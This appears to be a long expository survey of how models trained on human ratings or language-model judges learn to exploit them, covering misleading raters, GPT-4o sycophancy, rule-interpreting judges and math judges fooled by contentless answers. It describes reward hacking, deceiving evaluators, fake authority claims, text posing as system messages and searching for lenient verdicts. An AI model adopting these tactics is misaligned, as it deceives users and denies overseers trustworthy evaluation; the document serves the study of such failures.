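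As in Hibbard's revised design, people kept labelling new behavior while the agent trained. Christiano and colleagues also tried collecting all the comparisons at the start. On the video game Pong, the agent then sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves. A program that knew the true score made the comparisons in this test, so no rater had made a mistake. The agent exploited the reward model, which had learned only part of the true reward from early play.

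### The robot that seemed to grasp

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which announced this work, describes a different failure. A simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The robot could learn this without knowing that anyone was watching, because raters approved of clips in which the hand covered the object, and training made such movements more common.

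More comparisons of the same kind would not have helped, because the reward model had correctly learned what raters approved of. The raters knew what grasping is, but they misjudged the robot's attempts because they were looking at a flat picture and could not tell how far the hand was from the object. OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene to help them judge depth, and reports that this fixed the problem. The lines supplied missing information, as a second camera would for the van on the blind side of the park gate, so this was a case of misleading evidence. OpenAI gives no figures on how often the robot did this.

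Lang, Foote and colleagues analyze the general problem mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024). Training on ratings maximizes how good events look to the rater, which can differ from how good they are. Suppose a user values a working software installation at 10 and a failed one at 0, and thinks that a log without error messages means an 80% chance of success. An assistant that fails and hides the error messages then gets a rating of 8. Lang and colleagues prove that if an assistant trained on ratings falls short of the best possible behavior, it must make its results look better than they are, sacrifice real value to make a good impression (for instance by filling the log with unnecessary detail), or both. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater.

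### Raters who approved more wrong answers

Anyone with a better view could see the robot's trick. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for a less obvious version in language models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They used two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, the model wrote a Python program, and students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct, during which they could write and run tests.

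The evaluators judged answers from before and after training without knowing which were which.

| Task and source of the training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong answers approved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, reward model fitted to ratings of this task | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model fitted to general chat preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
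| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Training barely changed how often the models were right. In the first row, the evaluators were wrong more than half the time after the model was trained. They used the full three minutes on the reading task in both conditions and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, so they had not become careless.

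The trained models invented more convincing evidence, such as statistics that were not in the passage, and argued for wrong answers without contradicting themselves. Their faulty programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied more on tests, and the programs often passed every test the evaluators wrote. The evaluators knew what a correct program is, so this is mostly a case of misleading evidence. Some of the effect may have come from a confident, consistent style regardless of content, which would be an artifact.

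None of these evaluators took part in training. The models in the reading task trained against reward models, but the programming task had too few human ratings to fit one. Wen and colleagues had noticed that people usually check a program with two or three simple tests, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the dataset. This written definition had an obvious gap, but because it copied people's habits, the trained model's programs also got past tests that people wrote later. When the researchers rewarded true correctness in a control run, the model got more answers right and misled evaluators far less often when it was wrong, so the flawed reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself.

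The models were small by later standards, and the evaluators had three minutes, which is too short to read the whole passage. Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limit or the evaluators' skill.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it on April 28. The updated model flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. ("Sycophancy" is the usual term for a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear.)

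OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published guidelines, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, changed how the model used memory, and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

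OpenAI did not publish the weights, but invented numbers show how they can change which answer scores higher. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on user approval, and a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If approval counts for 20% of the total, the frank answer wins by 0.72 to 0.58. If it counts for half, the flattering answer wins by 0.70 to 0.60. With these same scores, the flattering answer wins whenever approval counts for more than 37.5%.

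OpenAI does not explain how it turned users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings into a reward. Reinforcement learning scores new answers that no user has rated, so a fitted model presumably predicted the ratings. Its predictions may have been correct, since users in a small trial before release also seemed to like the update. The main weakness was treating users' approval as the test of a good answer. That test rewards flattery, so this was largely a semantic exploit. Misleading evidence also played some part, since a user who likes being told to quit a job does not yet know how quitting will turn out. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

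The checks before release had the same weakness. The model generally did well on automated tests of its behavior, but none of the ones used to approve a release measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though they did not name sycophancy and some were more concerned about its tone. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the favorable trial, and it released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

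OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its release process and promised to let behavior problems block a release even when user trials look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers try some updates early. The company did not say it would stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT 4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought including them at all was risky.

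### How a slight preference for agreement grows

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on ratings makes a model more sycophantic. In their idealized account, training multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is how strongly training optimizes for reward, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief 20% of the time, and the reward model gives agreeing answers 1 point more than correcting ones. After training, the model agrees about 40% of the time with β = 1 and about 83% of the time with β = 3. If it had agreed only 0.1% of the time before training, it would agree about 2% of the time with β = 3, so a model that is already confident of the truth is much less likely to become sycophantic.

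To see how often reward models favor agreement, Shapira and colleagues wrote prompts in which a user suggests a wrong answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. They then drew several answers from a model and kept the one with the highest score. Drawing more answers made the kept answers more sycophantic on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and less sycophantic on the others, as the theory predicts.

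They trace the bias to the raters and suggest that it is strongest when people rate answers to their own questions, because the person asking may hold the misconception in the question. ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings come from such people. Using independent raters might therefore help, but they have not tested this conjecture.

### More time, later ratings and expert raters

There is only weak evidence that giving raters more time fixes rushed judgments. The first reward model in Wen and colleagues' table came from ratings made without a time limit, and the model trained against it still misled evaluators. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) let participants research a language model's answers online. Participants became more confident in the answers afterwards, even the wrong ones.

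Asking for the rating later looks more promising. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained one shopping assistant on ratings given right after a conversation, and another on ratings given after the judge learned something about how the purchase turned out. They tested both on 200 people. Immediate satisfaction was similar, at 3.74 out of 5 for the first assistant and 3.69 for the second. Once buyers learned whether the product met their requirements, satisfaction fell to 2.65 with the first assistant but was 3.71 with the second. The regret rate was 64% with the first and 23% with the second.

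However, the people only tested the finished assistants. During training, a language model played the customer and supplied the ratings. It is also much easier to simulate whether a television has the right resolution than the consequences of advice about a marriage.

Expertise sometimes helps. OpenAI's testers noticed something that the user trial had missed, but this is one incident, and the company drew the lesson afterwards. The experienced programmers in Wen and colleagues' study still approved nearly half of the wrong programs. Practice had a clearer effect in the fact-checking study *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), where the accuracy of unaided raters rose from 75.1% to 82.7% between the first and last rounds.

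### Better views and help from models

The white lines stopped the robot's trick by improving the raters' view, but this kind of fix is harder when nobody knows what the raters are missing. Lang and colleagues show that designers can sometimes correct for a limited view if they know what raters believe about the hidden part. In other cases, several different sets of values fit the ratings equally well, and no amount of extra feedback of the same kind would identify the right one.

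Another way to help raters see more is to have a model gather evidence for them. Jain and colleagues tested this on factual claims written by Google's Gemini models. A fact-checking model alone was right 87.7% of the time. The researchers kept its verdict when it was confident and passed the other claims to people, which raised accuracy to 89.3%. When the people also saw the model's search results and the quotations it had selected, accuracy rose to 91.3%.

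Showing raters the model's reasoning and verdict as well was no better. They did well where the model was right but worse than unaided raters where it was wrong. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) warns of this, since a rater who gets a persuasive answer may simply defer to it. The benefit of the quotations also disappeared once the raters had more practice, and by then showing them the full output with its confidence score made them less accurate.

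Later results on a wider range of tasks are less encouraging. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found that passing uncertain cases to people raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%. People were right where the model was wrong on just 8.9% of the questions, and the model's confidence poorly predicted which ones. On the questions where the model was least confident, showing people the model's two most likely answers with explanations raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's accuracy alone. Most of the gain came from people adopting correct suggestions, and the improvement was not statistically significant where the model was wrong. Breaking the task into smaller questions did not help people detect deception.

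Recchia and colleagues found that reading arguments for both possible answers helped people when the model was wrong, but gave no overall advantage. These three studies measured accuracy on fixed sets of answers, and none trained a model to win the approval of the assisted raters. A model trained this way might learn to select misleading quotations.

Shapira and colleagues propose changing the reward instead of the raters, by subtracting a penalty whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. In the example above, a penalty of 1 point would cancel the advantage of agreeing and keep agreement at 20%. They justify the size of the penalty theoretically, though they cite earlier work in which such penalties reduced sycophancy. The penalty requires a detector that recognizes agreement even when an answer only hints at it. Shapira and colleagues expect any practical detector to make errors, and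 a model trained against it could learn to exploit those errors.

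## Whether language models apply a rule's purpose as people do

A language model can judge far more cases than human raters have time for, and a developer can tell it in words what a rule says and what the rule is for. In Constitutional AI, a training method used by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, a model decides which of two answers better follows a written principle, and its choices serve as the training signal. Such a judge can close the gaps in a literal rule only if it gives weight to the rule's purpose. If it doesn't do this on ordinary cases, it can't be expected to do it on cases chosen to defeat it.

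### The shoe rule and its four visitors

Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, ran five experiments on 13 models to find out whether models weigh a rule's text and purpose as people do. They used Hart's park rule, a ban on dogs in a restaurant, a ban on shooting wild animals and a ban on shoes in an apartment. The shoe rule exists to keep the floor clean, and four kinds of visitor test it:

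| Visitor | Breaks the wording | Defeats the purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wears dirty boots | Yes | Yes |
| Wears brand-new shoes | Yes | No |
| Walks in barefoot with dirty feet | No | Yes |
| Walks in barefoot with clean feet | No | No |

A literal judge wrongly flags the new shoes, which resemble Fuller's truck memorial, and wrongly allows the dirty feet, which resemble his man with the blanket.

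In the first experiment, 115 people and four models (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro and Llama 3.2) rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that someone had broken the rule. Each model answered in 240 separate runs. The original scenarios were already online and a model might have memorized the human answers, so Nunes and colleagues wrote a matching set after the models' training data ended. In the restaurant scenario, for example, a naughty pet monkey became a squawking parrot.

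Both a rule's text and its purpose affected every model's ratings. Violating the text raised people's ratings by about 3.1 points in the old scenarios and 2.8 in the new ones. It raised the models' ratings by 3.1 to 4.2 points in the old scenarios and 2.6 to 3.5 in the new ones. Purpose had a larger effect on the models' ratings in the new scenarios (2.4 to 3.2 points) than in the old ones (1.7 to 2.6).

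Nunes and colleagues designed the two sets of scenarios to be equivalent, but people unexpectedly relied less on the wording in the new set. The models shifted in the same direction, although they could not have seen any human answers to the new scenarios, which is good evidence against memorization. But replacing a monkey with a parrot creates a new instance of a familiar pattern, which is much easier to judge than the unforeseen cases Waismann had in mind.

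In the second experiment, four newer and cheaper models judged the same scenarios under four versions of the instructions, with the rating scale sometimes reversed. These changes affected the ratings, but text and purpose still influenced them throughout. The correlation between a model's average ratings and people's was at least 0.775, with a median of about 0.91.

### What a high correlation can hide

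In half of these cases, the rule's text and purpose lead to the same answer. A judge that ignored purpose would get those cases right, so its answers would correlate well with people's overall.

Human data from an earlier experiment show how well. Participants who had to wait 15 seconds before answering were 66 percentage points more likely to see a violation if someone broke the wording, and 24 points more likely if someone defeated the purpose. Leaving aside differences between scenarios, a purely literal judge would have a correlation with these people of

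0.657 / √(0.657² + 0.242²) ≈ 0.94

Participants who had to answer within four seconds gave purpose more weight. For them the two effects were 48 and 39 points, and the literal judge's correlation would be about 0.78.

Cases in which text and purpose conflict are more informative. Some break only the rule's wording, like the new shoes, and others defeat only its purpose, like the dirty feet. Subtracting the purpose effect from the text effect gives the gap between how often a person or model condemns the first kind and how often they condemn the second kind. For people who had to wait, the gap was about 42 points. Nunes and colleagues gave the models the same scenarios with a reminder to reflect for 15 seconds. Claude 3 Opus condemned 98% of the first kind and 24% of the second, a gap of 74 points. Gemini Pro condemned 70% and 49%, a gap of 21.

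Claude 3 and Gemini both took account of a rule's purpose, but Claude 3 was much more literal than people, and more literal than Gemini. It would have admitted the visitor with dirty feet about three times out of four. Both models are old, but the calculation applies to any judge whose makers report only an overall correlation.

The reminder about time should not have mattered, since the models answered with a single number and had no extra time to use. It did not affect GPT-4o or Llama. Gemini judged 54% of the wording-only cases to be violations when the reminder mentioned four seconds and 70% when it mentioned 15. The reminder also changed the verdicts of all four newer models, two of them in the same direction as people's. Nunes and colleagues found these effects much less stable across instructions than those of text and purpose. Even so, an irrelevant sentence that changes verdicts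 could be used in an artifact exploit.

The last experiment varied how much five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, could reason before answering. Three showed no detectable change. In Claude Sonnet 5, the effect of breaking the rule's wording fell from 79 points at low reasoning effort to 69 at high effort. GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, classified more cases as violations at low effort than at medium or high.

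Nunes and colleagues conclude that models mostly apply rules fluently, without needing step-by-step reasoning. If so, more reasoning is unlikely to help much when a model used as a judge gives purpose too little weight. In a small sample of written reasoning, they found that the models' reasoning tended to rely on the wording even when someone had followed the rule's wording but defeated its purpose.

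### Five judges and 56 principles

The shoe scenario states the rule's purpose, which the principles that AI developers write often leave out. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) took 56 principles from the constitution that Anthropic had published for Claude and turned each into a rule about a chatbot's response. Five open-weight models then judged whether responses in real conversations complied, using 1,000 conversations for all 56 rules and 5,000 for the five most disputed rules.

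For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. Infrequent departures by each judge are enough to produce this, since five judges who each independently depart from the usual answer 13% of the time will fail to be unanimous in about half of the cases. But for two rules, the judges disagreed in more than 85% of the conversations. One of these rules requires a response to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", and it is hard to say how a recipe or a piece of computer code would do that.

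He and colleagues also told the judges to read each rule narrowly, by its words, or broadly, by its general aim. When the two instructions led to opposite verdicts, the researchers checked which verdict the same judge had given without instruction. All five judges leaned toward the broad reading on average, though most read a rule against toxicity, racism and sexism narrowly.

Reading a rule broadly can differ from reading it by its purpose. In the park example, a broad reading of "vehicle" covers bicycles and perhaps prams, while a reading by purpose might allow the truck memorial, which the plain word excludes. These models' tendency to read terms broadly therefore does not show that they would handle Fuller's cases well.

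Prescribing a method made the judges more consistent. He and colleagues tried 12 methods adapted from the principles that American judges use to interpret statutes. On the five most disputed rules, the judges disagreed most, or nearly most, when they had no prescribed method. The improvement varied by rule, and only a few methods helped with the rule about humanity's benefit. Agreement can also be harmful if all the judges use the wrong method. For example, five judges who all read the shoe rule narrowly would agree to let in someone with dirty feet.

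Rewriting the rules had a larger effect, though He and colleagues tested it on only one model, which applied each of the 12 methods in turn. They measured disagreement among the 12 verdicts by entropy, which is 0 when all the verdicts match and 1 when they split evenly. A rule that a response "must minimize overall threats to humanity" scored 0.413 on average, about the same as when one verdict in 12 differs from the rest. After another model rewrote the rule to require that the response prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm, the score fell to 0.033.

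Some of this agreement may have come from making the rules easier to satisfy. One original rule required a response to discourage and oppose torture and slavery. The revised rule only forbids promoting or condoning them, and disagreement fell from 0.265 to 0.027. A soup recipe plainly complies with the revised rule, but it is unclear whether it complies with the original. Most of the seven people who compared the versions saw no substantial change of meaning, yet a response that describes slavery with indifference might break the old rule and pass the new one. *At the boundary* (Ho, Nyarko and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the study when it appeared in a scientific journal, lists as an open question how to refine rules without merely making them consistent.

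### One rule among 57

*Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) shows that a judge model's verdicts change depending on whether a developer gives it the rules one at a time or all together. The researchers simplified OpenAI's published specification of how its models should behave into 57 rules. Six judge models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, applied these rules to 500 conversations, once with the whole set in view and once rule by rule.

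In one conversation, a user asks whether melatonin is safe for a 10-year-old, and the chatbot answers that it generally is and suggests trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it was given only the rule about regulated advice, but found none when it was given all 57 rules.

Depending on the judge, 65% to 79% of the rules showed a statistically significant change, almost always toward leniency. Many of the largest changes were in style rules, such as the one to be concise. But judges also became more lenient about rules that OpenAI ranks above all others, including those on staying within an agreed scope of action and on preventing imminent harm.

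Liao and colleagues call a judge inconsistent if its verdict on a whole set of rules conflicts with its verdicts on the individual rules, counting the set as broken if any one rule is. Judges were inconsistent in roughly 10–30% of conversations with two rules and 40–80% with all 57. Part of that rise may come from the greater number of chances for error. If a judge wrongly sees a violation 1% of the time and its errors are independent, it will raise at least one false alarm over 57 separate rules in about 44% of conversations. But the leniency is real, because having more chances for error can't explain why judges found fewer violations of the same individual rule.

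It is less clear which verdict is right. Lawyers also read a provision in light of the provisions around it, and a long answer may not deserve blame for breaking a brevity rule if another rule requires thoroughness. Liao and colleagues accept this, but object that the judge makes the trade-off without stating it, so a rule meant to be absolute can become one consideration among many.

Telling the judge to go through every rule before its final verdict helped three models and made two worse. Training worked better: Liao and colleagues used GRPO to reward Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google, when its verdict on the whole set of rules matched the one implied by its earlier verdicts on each rule. Its inconsistency rate on new conversations fell from 70.9% to 37.5%. The trained model changed 36.4% of its verdicts on the whole set but only 3.7% of its verdicts on individual rules, so it had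 not just learned to approve everything.

The reward measures agreement with the model's own separate verdicts. If those verdicts contain false alarms, training teaches the model to repeat them. Liao and colleagues note that training could equally well go in the other direction, and want developers to make the choice openly. They also had a program revise the rules without changing the judge. The two best revisions added explicit priorities and exemptions. With these revisions, the judge went from inconsistent to consistent on 17.8% and 21.4% of all test conversations, and from consistent to inconsistent on about 4%.

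### The case for relying on language models

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue in *Law-Following AI* that language models can already read open-textured laws and reason about them with some reliability. Laws would then not have to be translated into code in advance, as lawyers who wrote about law-abiding machines used to assume. A machine that relied on such a translation would have all the gaps of a written definition. An AI agent could instead look up the law, keep up with changes to it and consult a human lawyer in hard cases. They therefore propose that the law require AI agents to refuse illegal orders, at least in high-stakes settings such as government.

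O'Keefe and colleagues' early evidence was mixed. On one benchmark, GPT-4 applied legal rules to facts correctly 82.2% of the time, but models recalled the rules correctly only 59.2% of the time. O'Keefe and colleagues relied more on the rate of improvement than on those scores, and models have improved a great deal since. In the new scenarios in the shoe and dog experiments, even the older models gave weight to a rule's purpose without anyone having coded it, which supports O'Keefe and colleagues on a narrower point.

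*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) argues more generally that a language model extends patterns in its training data much as a judge extends patterns in past cases to a new one. When several extensions fit equally well, both need principles to choose between them. Caputo concludes that AI developers can learn from the long debate over how judges should decide cases, and that models already act like judges when they interpret language and choose between courses of action.

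The comparison describes the task fairly, but a court involves more than one person interpreting a text. He and colleagues point out that AI training has no equivalent of appellate review. Tax judges also hear from an opposing side and can demand documents, while a language-model judge usually receives one text and returns one verdict. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), a law journal critique, more broadly rejects letting language models interpret contracts and statutes, partly because fluent text does not make an interpretation legitimate.

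### Changes of wording and shared errors

American judges have begun asking chatbots what ordinary people mean by a word. In one case the word was "landscaping", and the court had to decide whether a contractor's insurance covered installing a trampoline. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested this use on 138 insurance disputes that about 1,300 people had already judged. They put each dispute to 15 models in nine wordings that should all lead to the same verdict. For instance, one wording asked whether the insurance covered the claim, and another asked whether the model disagreed that it did.

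Only nine of the 2,070 pairings of a model with a dispute produced the same verdict in all nine wordings. Most of the models were small, and some wordings contained double negatives that confuse people too. GPT-4, the strongest model, gave the same answer to seven or eight of the nine wordings in 120 of the 138 disputes. With the best wording and a cut-off fitted to the human answers, its output predicted the majority's view 83% of the time.

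GPT-4 also made mistakes unrelated to phrasing. In one dispute, a policy covers damage from a sudden flow of water from an internal source, and a sculptor's bathtub full of paint leaks through the floor. GPT-4 strongly favored paying the claim, but only 17% of people thought the policy covered it. A policyholder who relied on that verdict would have found a semantic exploit, rather than an artifact such as a favorable answer produced by adding a "not" to the question.

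Newer models may be more consistent. In the shoe experiments, the effects of text and purpose persisted when the general instructions and the scale changed. But those effects are averages over many runs, so individual verdicts could still have changed.

The opposite problem is that copies of one model make the same mistake everywhere. In the first shoe experiment, people's ratings of the same case had an average standard deviation of 1.16 points, while the models' averages were between 0.57 and 0.70. Although Nunes and colleagues had adjusted each model's randomness to match people as closely as possible, some models still gave identical answers to some cases every time.

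Lower variance is not a fault in a single judge, and asking one model 240 times is more like asking one person 240 times than asking 240 people. But lower variance matters when one model replaces many judges. Suppose 100 parks each employ an attendant, and 30 of the attendants would wrongly admit a certain cart. A driver who gets past one of them will still be turned away at most of the other parks. If copies of one model control all 100 gates and the model misjudges the cart every time, a driver who gets past one gate can get past all of them.

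O'Keefe and colleagues have a similar worry that if one district judge had the power to change how every AI agent reads a law, that judge's mistakes and peculiar views would spread at once. They suggest that panels of judges, drawn at random from around the country, should first settle disputes about how agents should read a law. A panel of different language models might also help, since the five models that judged the 56 principles often disagreed. But disagreement protects a rule only if the agent can't choose its judge, because an agent that can choose needs to find only one lenient model.

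### Why agreement with people may not survive a search

Even a correlation of 0.9 leaves room for exploits. Suppose the model's ratings and people's ratings are jointly normal with that correlation, and the gate opens whenever the model's rating is below average. Plans that people rate 1.5 standard deviations above average are fairly clear violations. The model's ratings of these plans will average 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35, with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 0.44. A plan passes only if its rating falls below 0, which is 1.35 / 0.44 ≈ 3.1 standard deviations below the average for these plans. This happens about once in 1,000 times, so an agent that can try 700 independent variants has an even chance of getting a violation through.

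The bell curve is an assumption, and real errors could be rarer or much more common where an agent looks. The experiments don't show which, because researchers chose scenarios to separate a rule's text from its purpose, not to find the model's worst mistakes. The correlation also compares averages over many runs, while an agent benefits from a single favorable verdict.

The insurance disputes come closest to testing a judge under pressure, although nobody trained a model against it. Purushothama and colleagues warn of "prompt shopping", in which an interested party rewords a question until the model gives the answer they want. GPT-4 predicted most people's views fairly well under the best wording, but in 133 of the 138 disputes at least one of the nine wordings reversed its usual verdict, so either side could have got the verdict it wanted within nine attempts. An agent in training usually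 can't reword the question put to its judge, but it writes the answer the judge reads and may get far more than nine attempts.

The experiments also stipulate the facts, so a dog described as a well-trained guide dog is one. A customer with a noisy pet could write the same description, but as with the fake truck memorial, the lie helps only if the judge makes exceptions for purpose. Claude 3 judged 89% to 98% of the cases that broke only a rule's wording to be violations, so the customer would gain little by lying to it. Gemini excused 30% to 46% of them, which would give the customer much more reason to lie.

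## Language-model judges of mathematics answers: predicting which flaw is exploited

Researchers have often trained models to answer mathematics problems by using a language-model judge's verdict as the reward, which nobody did in the experiments on shoes and insurance policies. They show the judge the correct answer and the model's answer, and ask whether the two match. Some judges return "correct" for an answer that contains no mathematics, such as a single punctuation mark.

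Mathematics is a useful test because researchers can check correctness without the judge. If the answer to a problem is 12, a simple program can compare the policy's final answer with 12, so researchers can identify every wrong answer the judge passes. The judge is also given the correct answer, which leaves little opportunity for evidence to mislead it.

### Why developers add a judge to the written checker

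Developers often start with a written checker, a program that compares answers by fixed rules. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three of these checkers and found that more than 99% of the answers they accepted were right. But the checkers rejected about 14% of correct answers on average, and they did worse on answers from stronger models. A checker may fail to match "3 hours" with "180 minutes", for example.

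When Huang and colleagues let a language-model judge review the answers that the rules had rejected, the policy's average score on six benchmarks rose from 55.0 to 57.3. The judge accepted many correct answers that the rules had wrongly rejected. But this arrangement accepts an answer if either check accepts it, so every answer the judge wrongly accepts gets through. The park gate was stricter because it required a plan to pass both checks.

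### Answers with no content

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, came across the problem when one of their training runs collapsed. They were training a 7-billion-parameter policy against a 72-billion-parameter judge. The policy stopped solving problems and, in 94% of its outputs, wrote only one stock phrase of the kind that normally introduces a solution. The judge accepted about 90% of these empty outputs as correct.

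They then tested a range of judges on ten contentless answers, which were either punctuation or opening phrases. The 72-billion-parameter judge accepted them 67% of the time on average, GPT-4o 15% and Claude 4 Sonnet 12%. On ordinary answers, the 72-billion-parameter judge had agreed with people almost as well as GPT-4o, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 against 0.90.

These are artifact exploits. Anyone who reads the same text would reject it, so the evidence is not misleading, and no plausible idea of a correct answer includes a punctuation mark. Some separately trained judges reject nearly all such answers. Other patterns in this literature include false claims of authority and text posing as a system message. They resemble the fake note about maintenance equipment at the park gate, but they give a judge that has the correct answer no reason to accept a wrong one.

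Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges sometimes solve the problem themselves and compare the reference with their own solution instead of the policy's. Removing the question from the judge's prompt cut the large judge's false passes from 88% to zero on one set of school problems, which fits this explanation. But on general reasoning questions, the rate fell only from 62% to 50%. Using a larger judge didn't reliably help either, since within one family of models, the judges with 32 and 72 billion parameters gave more false passes than those with 7 and 14 billion.

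### Exposure

Knowing which patterns a judge accepts is not enough to predict which one a policy will exploit. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a small model to be a better judge. After about 450 training steps, the policy they trained against this judge began to exploit it with single symbols and long strings of gibberish. The policy did not exploit the model as it was before fine-tuning, although that model also accepted symbols about 24% of the time.

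Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, argue that the policy's own habits supply the missing factor. Training can reinforce a pattern only if the policy produces it and the judge rewards it. They multiply the two rates and call the result the pattern's exposure:

exposure = responses per step × policy's rate of producing the pattern × judge's false-pass rate

It is the expected number of rewarded responses per training step that show a given pattern at the start of training. In one run, with 256 responses per step, the two main patterns were falsely claiming authority and claiming to have explained an answer without working it out.

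| Pattern | Share of the policy's responses | Responses per step | False-pass rate | Exposure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claim of authority | 2.13% | 5.5 | 61% | 3.3 |
| Claim to have explained | 0.59% | 1.5 | 90% | 1.4 |

The judge was much more likely to accept the claim to have explained than the claim of authority. But the policy made the claim of authority more than three times as often, so it received more than twice as many rewards for that claim. The policy exploited the claim of authority first, at step 60.

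### How Lyu and colleagues tested the prediction

The researchers trained a policy model with 1.5 billion parameters on problems with whole-number answers. They looked for 14 kinds of contentless answer, 13 from Huang and colleagues and one from Zhao and colleagues. To measure the false-pass rates, they gave each judge one example of each kind on 471 problems. A rule-based checker, hidden from the policy, recorded whether each answer was correct. It agreed with a blind check by hand on 195 of 200 responses, and the other five were correct answers in the wrong format.

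Only 19 of the untouched policy's 174,760 sampled responses contained one of these patterns, so exposure would have been below 0.03 even if a judge had accepted all of them. The researchers therefore planted the patterns before the main training by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, some of which they replaced with contentless ones. They made three versions of the policy, and each pattern made up 0.3% of the examples for one version, 1.2% for another and 4.0% for the third. This separated how often the policy produced a pattern from how readily a judge accepted it.

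Lyu and colleagues then recorded every exposure score and trained the policy for 300 steps in each of 36 main runs, using seven judges:

- 24 runs combined four judges, three versions of the policy, and either hard or easy problems.
- Nine runs tested three further judges on hard problems.
- Three runs used a policy with no planted patterns.

They counted a pattern as exploited once its share of wrong but accepted outputs had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two successive checks.

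The policy exploited a judge in 12 of the 36 runs. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure, which is the product of the false-pass rate and the rate of production. That pattern also had the highest false-pass rate in 6 of these runs and the highest rate of production in 2. In 5, it had the highest value for neither rate.

The false-pass rate alone still did well at an easier task, telling exploited patterns from unexploited ones. In random pairs of one exploited and one unexploited pattern from the 24 runs with the first four judges, exposure ranked the exploited pattern higher 97.4% of the time, and the false-pass rate did so 93.7% of the time. Auditing only the judge can therefore show roughly which patterns are dangerous, but it is much worse for predicting which one will be exploited first.

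Exposure also predicted when exploitation would begin. According to the formula Lyu and colleagues fitted to their results, a pattern with an exposure of 2 takes over at about step 138, and one with an exposure of 4 at about step 68. Doubling the exposure roughly halves the wait, as we would expect if a pattern must be rewarded a fairly fixed number of times before it takes over.

One weakness of the main runs is that planted text made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples. In six further runs, the researchers planted only two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples, and chose each pair so that exposure and one of its two factors gave different predictions. Exposure correctly predicted which pattern would be exploited first in all six runs. In four of them, that pattern was the one the judge accepted less often, and in the other two it was the one the policy produced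 less often. Exploitation began within the predicted range, though always earlier than the central estimate. The researchers trained only from starting points where the two patterns clearly differed in exposure, so these runs do not show how well exposure separates patterns that are nearly tied.

### A more accurate judge that failed more often

Lyu and colleagues included both judges from Huang and colleagues' puzzle and compared their accuracy on ordinary answers with what happened in training on hard problems. The table also includes xVerify, a judge that gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning.

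| Judge | Accuracy on ordinary answers | Accepts a lone symbol | Accepts a stock opening | Runs with exploitation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original small model | 93.3% | 13% | 37% | 1 of 3 |
| Same model, fine-tuned as a judge | 97.9% | 63% | 61% | 3 of 3 |
| xVerify | 98.5% | at most 0.4% | at most 0.4% | none |

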